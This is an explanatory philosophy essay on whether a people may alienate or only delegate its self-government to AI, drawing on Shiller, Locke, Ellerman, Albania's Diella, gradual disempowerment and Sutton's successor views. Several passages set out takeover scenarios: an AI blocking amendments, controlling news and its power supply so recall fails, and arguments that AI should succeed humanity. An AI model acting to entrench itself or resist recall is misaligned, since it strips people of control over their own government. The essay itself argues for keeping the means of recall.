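In *On the Survival of Humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two reasons for keeping humanity going. The first is that we should maximise the number of happy lives, other things being equal. This conflicts with what he calls the Intuition of Neutrality, which is roughly that adding a happy person does not in itself make the world better or worse. The intuition explains why a childless couple seem to have done nothing wrong. The philosopher John Broome objects that such neutrality is "greedy". If adding a person is neutral, then adding a person while making someone else slightly worse off may also be neutral, so the harm no longer counts.

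Frick's other reason is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and the right response to that value is to keep humanity going. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen connects this with the view that we have reason to conserve valuable things that already exist. Unlike Jonas's duty, this reason could also apply to a single people, whose language and way of life may be worth conserving even if the rest of humanity is thriving.

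But neither reason makes the decision void. In Olsthoorn's terms, humanity's final value looks like an external rather than internal limit on what people may do. That value may give them a strong reason to have children, and it may be sad or even wrong if none do, but it doesn't follow that they lack the right to decline.

### Making way for something better

Derek Shiller thinks that extinction could be a good thing to choose. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), he argues that if we can create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, we should let them take our place. He assumes that we will be able to give them every morally relevant feature of a natural mind, including consciousness, love and creativity, and that we can fairly easily leave out our vices, such as cruelty, and our tendency to age and fall ill. The argument then runs:

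1. We should not benefit ourselves at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who those generations are.
2. There is no good way to accept this and deny that we should greatly benefit future generations when it costs us comparatively little.
3. Human lives use land, energy and effort that could support artificial beings with much better lives.
4. If humanity dies out gradually and in comfort, the cost to us is comparatively small.
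5. So we should let humanity die out and leave our resources to them.

Shiller's proposal is gentler than it sounds, because he rules out force and suicide and says that anyone who wants children may have them. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He claims that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do, but not that we are obliged to do it. He cites Lenman for the view that an early end to humanity is not bad in itself, and thinks this is especially plausible if something better follows. Danaher lends him some support in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. That might also relieve the despair that Scheffler expects.

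Some people would rather improve human beings than replace them. Shiller replies that designing good lives from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that evolved for survival, and that even perfected humans would need far more food and space than artificial beings would. Others value humanity for adding to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and that we could keep small communities of humans. But if we kept them, humanity would not be extinct, and even Jonas might have little to object to.

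Jonas's argument from responsibility has another problem here because it assumes that only humans can bear responsibility, as *Responsibility to Others in the Future* notes. If Shiller's beings could bear it too, responsibility would continue to exist without us. Frick's appeal to humanity's final value similarly depends on what counts as humanity. *‘Humanity’*, an essay that discusses Frick's paper, suggests that we use the word almost as if it named a corporate entity, independent of its parts. If so, artificial beings might carry on humanity as new members carry on a club.

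The weakest step in Shiller's argument is probably step 2. If we leave our descendants a ruined world, they can ask why we did so little. Nobody has a similar complaint if we have human children instead of creating artificial beings, since our children will hardly object that we should have made something else in their place. Shiller thinks we must compare levels of well-being, not the complaints of particular people, because our choices determine who will exist. But someone who accepts Finneron-Burns's contractualism can reject that comparison and still think it wrong to ruin the world.

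Shiller's case depends on outcomes, and it is fair to ask where his ban on force comes from. Let *c* be the total cost to existing people and *b* the benefit to each generation of artificial beings. Over *n* generations the benefit is

*n* × *b*

Shiller says that a perpetual utopia would strengthen the case, because the benefits would keep accruing. But any loss to us, *c*, is small compared with the total benefit, *nb*, if *n* is large enough. So the condition that we lose comparatively little by being replaced would not protect a minority who wanted to go on having children. Shiller protects them by mentioning a right to reproductive autonomy, which his argument about benefits does not establish.

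Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three positions on extinction. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. On further-loss views, the end of humanity is an additional loss. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if we died out. Torres applies these views to extinction caused by a superintelligence with the wrong values. This case is very different from Shiller's because nobody has chosen the extinction. Even a pro-extinctionist could object to being killed.

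If everyone freely chose to have no children and left the land to artificial beings, a defender of inalienable rights would have no reason to call the choice void. She might think it sad or foolish, and could disagree with Shiller about that, but not about anyone's rights. They would disagree about rights if a majority voted to forbid births, or to hand over the land that the remaining humans needed to live on, and defended the vote on the grounds that the successors would live well. If only outcomes mattered, a large enough benefit would justify the vote. A defender of inalienable rights would answer that the benefit is irrelevant to whether the majority had the power to do it. Similarly, a forged will that leaves a fortune to a children's hospital is void, even though the hospital may use the money far better than the heirs would.

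## When would handing power to AI be alienation, and when only delegation?

A people that cannot give away its power to govern itself can still lend that power for a time. Voters do this when they elect a parliament, and few would call that slavery. An inalienability argument against AI rule therefore has to show that a particular arrangement gives power away rather than lends it. Medieval lawyers argued about this distinction for centuries because a sentence they had inherited from Roman law could describe either a gift or a loan of power.

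### What the Romans gave their emperor

The jurist Ulpian wrote that whatever pleases the emperor has the force of law, because the Roman people had yielded all their power to him by an enactment called the *lex regia*. Ellerman (2005), in *Translatio versus Concessio*, follows the dispute over what this enactment did. Some lawyers read it as a *translatio*, a transfer that the people could never undo. Others read it as a *concessio*, which gave the emperor only the use of a power that the people could take back.

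Thomas Aquinas held that a legitimate government needs the people's consent, but according to a historian Ellerman quotes, he thought the people alienate their authority when they set up a ruler. Marsilius of Padua and Bartolus of Sassoferrato, writing in the fourteenth century, thought the people only delegate it. On their view, a ruler is an official whom his subjects appoint and may dismiss.

So both sides appealed to consent. Ellerman thinks modern liberals have forgotten this and assume that autocrats always relied on force. Around 1310, Engelbert of Volkersdorf claimed that all kingdoms began with a contract of subjection. In 1612, the Spanish philosopher Francisco Suárez argued that a man can sell his liberty because he owns it, and that a whole people can do the same. Even a free and unanimous vote for an AI ruler would therefore not settle whether the voters had alienated their power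 or only delegated it. That would depend on what they had agreed to, and whether the AI would govern in their name.

Ellerman also thinks alienation is impossible, for the same reason that a hired criminal cannot pass his guilt to his employer. People who sign a contract of subjection still have to decide to obey each time. The law may count their obedience as a completed transfer, but courts drop this fiction when it suits them. For example, an Alabama court before the Civil War treated slaves as things in civil matters but as persons when they committed crimes.

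Ellerman's argument is more convincing about a person's own actions than about the government of a country. Setting a tax rate isn't one of a citizen's own actions, so if a people lets someone else set it, that person really does decide it, just as the new owner of a shovel decides where to dig. Human rulers still need a great deal of obedience from soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, each of whom remains responsible for what he does. An AI that policed the streets and collected taxes with machines would need much less, and the more of the work it did itself, the less Ellerman's argument would apply. It is still disputed whether a people can transfer the right to govern as well as the work of governing.

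### Making laws and making legislators

Locke says in §141 of the *Second Treatise of Government* that a legislature cannot transfer its power to make laws, because it holds only "a delegated power from the people", who authorised it "to make laws, and not to make legislators". Similarly, a babysitter may decide when the children go to bed, but she may not hand them over to another babysitter. By Locke's reasoning, an act of parliament that let an AI legislate in parliament's place would be void, even if every member voted for it and the AI wrote excellent laws.

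Taken strictly, §141 would also void many ordinary regulations, because modern parliaments often let ministers make them. On a milder and more plausible reading, the minister is helping parliament to legislate rather than replacing it, provided that parliament limits the minister's powers, can cancel any regulation and answers to the voters for the results. An AI could set speed limits on the same terms.

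Locke writes that "the people alone can appoint the form of the commonwealth", and in §136 that the community may put the legislative power "into such hands as they think fit". Neither passage limits the choice to humans, so a referendum could apparently make an AI the legislature.

But the AI would hold this power on the same terms as any other legislature. It would have to govern by published, standing laws that are the same for rich and poor. An AI that decided each case on its merits, by reasoning nobody could see in advance, would break this condition even if it decided well. In §142 Locke also forbids a legislature to raise taxes without the consent of the people or their deputies, which he says matters particularly where the legislature is always in session. An AI legislature would presumably never adjourn, so it would need that consent before raising a tax.

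Locke is less clear about whether the people could change their mind. In §134 he calls the legislature "sacred and unalterable in the hands where the community have once placed it". In §149 he lets the people remove a legislature that betrays its trust, but he does not say that they may remove one whenever they like. An AI that never betrayed its trust might therefore stay in office for ever. But Locke also makes the people the judge of whether their trustees have failed. If the people can judge that an AI has failed and remove it, they keep the most important part of the right to recall. An AI that nobody could overrule about whether it had failed would no longer be a trustee.

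### Four questions to ask about a transfer

The definitions of alienating and delegating turn on whether the people keeps the authority to take power back. For AI it helps to ask four questions:

1. How much power does the AI receive?
2. Does the law allow the people to take it back?
3. If they tried, would it work?
4. Would anyone remain to try?

The second question decides whether the people has alienated its power in law, but a people that has not done so can still be helpless. Suppose a homeowner hires an agent to manage her house, and years later he has changed the locks and holds the only key. She still has the right to dismiss him, he has no right to stay, and a locksmith who lets her in does him no wrong. She has alienated nothing, but she cannot get into her house. A people in her position is in subjection because it lacks the means to remove its ruler, even though the ruler's power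 is legally on loan.

An authority that nobody could in practice take back still counts as delegated, in the sense that the AI would have no right to keep it. But if voters knowingly destroyed every means of taking it back and kept the right to do so only on paper, we should treat the vote as an attempt to alienate it, even if they called it delegation. Locke's argument in §149 applies to the means of a people's preservation as well as to the preservation itself.

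The table applies the questions to four cases.

| Case | Power handed over | Recall in law | Recall in practice | Anyone left? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI drafts laws, which parliament may repeal | Little, if parliament must first pass them | Yes | Yes, while members can manage without it | Yes |
| Diella, Albania's virtual minister | None, on the Constitutional Court's view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
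| A constitution gives an AI final authority | All of it | Only if the AI cannot block an amendment | Doubtful | Yes |
| The people votes for AI to replace it | All of it, sooner or later | Yes, if the vote works like a will | Less and less | No |

The drafting case depends heavily on what happens when parliament does nothing. Suppose an AI produces 200 bills a week and members have time to understand 20. If a bill becomes law only after members have understood it and voted for it, 180 bills wait. If every bill becomes law unless parliament objects, 90 per cent of new laws take effect without any member having understood them. Parliament can repeal any law under either rule, but under the second the AI does most of the legislating. Parliament could correct this by making each law expire after two years unless members renew it.

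### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began as a chatbot that helped Albanians use e-Albania, the government's online portal. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave it the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence and a role in public procurement. It has no ministry, staff or budget of its own, and the national information society agency, AKSHI, runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

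A year later, the government had still not named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026). The head of the public procurement agency said the project was still in development and officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Prosecutors had charged AKSHI's director in an investigation into rigged tenders, but had found no sign that anyone used Diella to rig them.

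Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella. The Court refused on 8 October 2026. It added that using AI cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

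The Court published its reasons in November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the Court described Diella as a platform without legal personality and said the decrees had not made it a cabinet member. Responsibility for anything an institution does through AI stays with the official to whom the law gives the power. Institutions must supervise such a system and be able to suspend it if someone may have tampered with the data.

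If the Court is right, Albania has handed over no power, and Diella is a minister only in name. But the Court never ruled on the merits. It rejected the case because the decrees did not lay down general rules and the members lacked standing. A concurring judge thought the first ground was enough and that the Court should have stopped there. Two other judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that the government cannot treat the title as a matter of image, according to the Albanian news report *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026).

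By November 2026, the government was still presenting Diella as a minister. Another Albanian report, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, describes a video in which the avatar introduced a new centralised procurement system. According to the video, version 4.0 was handling about 20,000 interactions a day on the portal.

The title probably matters less than the habits of the officials who use the platform. If an official signs every contract that the software recommends, he holds the power in law, but the software in effect decides who gets the contracts. He remains responsible under the Court's principle, but this helps only if people know who he is.

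### Who has the last word?

Suppose a country adopts, by referendum, a constitution that gives an AI the final say on every law, budget and appeal. Supporters could point out that many countries already give a constitutional court the last word without enslaving their citizens to its judges. But judges decide only the cases that others bring, they eventually retire, and voters can amend the constitution if they dislike a ruling.

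The AI's position would be similar only if the people could amend the constitution without its permission. A company that needs an employee's consent to dismiss him has no power to dismiss him. Likewise, a people that needed the AI's approval to remove it would have alienated its power to govern itself. Those who voted no, and everyone born later, could then object as they could to any ruler they had no power to remove. Ellerman's *A Theory of Inalienability* lists three kinds of contract that liberal democracies now treat as invalid: voluntary slavery, coverture (under which a wife's legal identity merged into her husband's) and undemocratic constitutions. The list describes what these societies do, but showing that they are right to do it takes a further argument.

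Whether the people has alienated its power does not depend on how well the AI governs. But good government by an AI may leave the people unable to use a right of recall. Mill feared that the subjects of a good despot would lose the habit of managing their own affairs.

Even with an amendment clause, recall might fail. Imagine that it takes four things: voters have to learn that something is wrong, a majority has to vote for removal, human officials have to be able to take over, and the machines have to stop. If each has a 90 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance that recall works is

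0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

If the AI also controls the news and its own power supply, the chances that voters learn the truth and that the machines stop might fall to 50 per cent each. The result is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.20

These numbers are invented, but a country could learn something about the real ones by running each ministry without AI for a month every year, much as offices hold fire drills. A government that refused to try this would give its citizens a reason to think that recall no longer worked.

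### Agents and heirs

A vote to replace humanity with AI is not quite delegation, because an agent must act on someone's behalf. In many legal systems, a power of attorney ends when the person who gave it dies. Similarly, once no humans were left, AI systems could not claim to govern as humanity's agents and would be more like its heirs.

A will transfers everything a person owns, but it takes nothing from him before he dies, and he can revoke it until then. Shiller's gradual replacement could work the same way. People would go on governing themselves while their numbers fell, and they could change their minds for as long as some of them could have children. People do not alienate a right to self-government by deciding who should have the country after they are all gone.

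But the voters might hand the police, the farmland and the power stations to AI immediately, and leave the humans to die out over the following century. That would be like a will that took effect while its maker was still alive and let his heirs decide whether he ate. The humans would spend the rest of their lives in subjection, and the youngest, who had no vote, would live under it longest.

### Losing control without a vote

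A people could also lose control of its government without anyone proposing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary competition could cause this, even if no AI system sought power.

In their account, people influence governments, economies and cultures explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need their work. A government funded by workers' taxes has a reason to keep workers healthy and fairly content, even if it doesn't care about them. We tend to overlook implicit influence because we have never been without it.

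Both kinds weaken if AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply. Companies that insist on human oversight lose customers to companies that do not. As wages shrink, households have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to serve them. Families stop paying to train their children for work that machines will soon do. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. The companies that profit from this can spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to slow the process.

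Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of economic power, until nearly all activity serves purposes that are not theirs. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems make more profitable use of the same resources. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible" and might even end in extinction.

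The argument is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so the economy depends on people now, but we can't infer from this how institutions would treat people they did not need. Pensioners do little paid work, and democracies look after them quite well, but workers pay for this and expect to be pensioners themselves one day. Norway has drawn a large part of its revenue from oil and remains a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve as police officers. These cases suggest that strong institutions can survive some loss of implicit influence, but in neither case have people lost anywhere near all of it.

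*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticises the mechanisms behind such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still needed in many jobs, they would keep much of their bargaining power.

A tax office could become unable to work without AI even though nobody ever decided that it should. The office might buy software that does the job better than its staff, and then stop hiring. If careers there last forty years and the staff are spread evenly across them, half will have left after twenty years and all of them after forty. The law would not have changed, and parliament could still cancel the software contract at any time, but nobody in the office would know how to assess a tax return.

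Inalienability arguments concern whether acts of consent are valid, and here there is no act to call void. The office was entitled to buy the software, and its staff were entitled to retire. There was no act to call void in universal childlessness either, but here the people survives, and its children grow up under institutions they have no means of changing.

The arguments can still show that nobody has acquired a right to rule them. Medieval writers held that a long-settled government had its subjects' tacit consent. Ellerman recounts that the American clergyman Samuel Seabury defended slavery the same way, claiming that once the institution was old enough, we must assume the slaves had agreed to it. When critics laughed at the idea that a fugitive slave had made a contract, he asked whether they had ever signed the social contract. The owners of AI systems might one day argue that everyone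 had accepted their systems by using them for forty years. If the right to self-government is inalienable, forty years of use cannot transfer it, and people are entitled to take back control whenever they can.

That is little comfort if they never find one. To say that they should keep the means of recall, we need a duty, and delegation can supply one. An agent who lets the only spare key to a house rust away has wronged the owner, even though her rights are unchanged. Similarly, a government that holds power on trust ought to preserve the people's ability to dismiss it and to manage without its machines. A minister who lets the last human tax assessors retire without replacing them breaches that duty. The duty may be burdensome to keep if other countries ignore it, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

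### Successors and their advocates

Some people think humanity should welcome its replacement as the leading form of intelligence. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning, is the best known of them. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) suggests that we can see AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step", and that if we do, we should welcome it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. He also compares the politics of AI to the politics of people, and thinks we should seek decentralised cooperation in both and avoid centralised control based on fear or safety.

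Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that at another talk he warned against confining AI agents to an inferior status and suggested they might eventually become our successors. He proposed that humans should not resist this, since we are not the final or ultimate beings, and should celebrate AI's achievements as an extension of our own civilisation. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades to arrive and to be an "unalloyed good" for the world.

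These claims are about what will happen and how good it will be, and they do not rely on anyone's consent. Sutton comes closest to consent in his preference for cooperation, since people who cooperate can normally refuse. His advice not to resist is also compatible with a right to resist, just as a doctor may urge an operation that the patient is free to decline.

But even if the handover is inevitable, it still requires her agreement, just as a son who is certain to inherit his father's house needs his father's permission to take it over early. And if AI agents do turn out to deserve better than an inferior status, that gives them a claim to freedom, not a claim to govern us, just as freeing a slave does not make him his former master's owner.

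Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast *The Trajectory*, asks what should come after humanity. In the notes to *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode with Sutton, he describes the task as working out how we should define and create a "worthy successor". What the successor should be like is a separate question from who would have to agree to it, just as even the best surgeon may not operate on a patient who has refused.

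The episode's title is true in the sense that no institution has ever governed humanity as a whole, so nobody is in a position to give away the future on humanity's behalf. There is still something to hand over, because particular peoples have some control over their own affairs. They regularly dismiss their governments, and a vote for an AI ruler would end that power.

### What public buy-in could authorise

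The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Under the statement, the ban would end only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed it.

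In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Institute complains that companies are pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without "broad public consent". Buy-in is weaker than consent, since a town can strongly favour a new airport even though the family under the flight path never agreed to it. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, cites the organisers' own polling, in which 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. The poll measures support for the ban, but not how much support would be enough to lift it.

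Suppose 64 per cent of a country's adults later came to favour building superintelligence. We let majorities impose some risks on everyone else, including risks from airports and nuclear reactors. This is tolerable partly because the losers can campaign to close the airport and may win. They would lose that chance with a superintelligence that nobody could control. Buy-in can therefore authorise construction in the ordinary democratic way only if the other condition, about control, really holds. Even then, a majority in one country could not accept the risk on behalf of people in another.

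It also matters who has control. If only the company that built the system can switch it off, the public cannot itself take back the power, however reliable the switch is. The statement does not specify who should have control. It also treats its two conditions as necessary for lifting the ban, but does not claim they are sufficient, and it concerns developing superintelligence, not letting it govern.

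Public support for a controllable system is at most support for delegating to it, not for being ruled by it. Anila Bisha, the actor who lent Diella her face and voice, makes a similar complaint in her lawsuit against the Albanian government. According to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026), she agreed to appear as a digital assistant on e-Albania but says nobody asked her about becoming a minister. The government calls her lawsuit meaningless, and the outcome will presumably depend on her contract. A public that had approved an assistant but got a ruler could make the same complaint without a contract.
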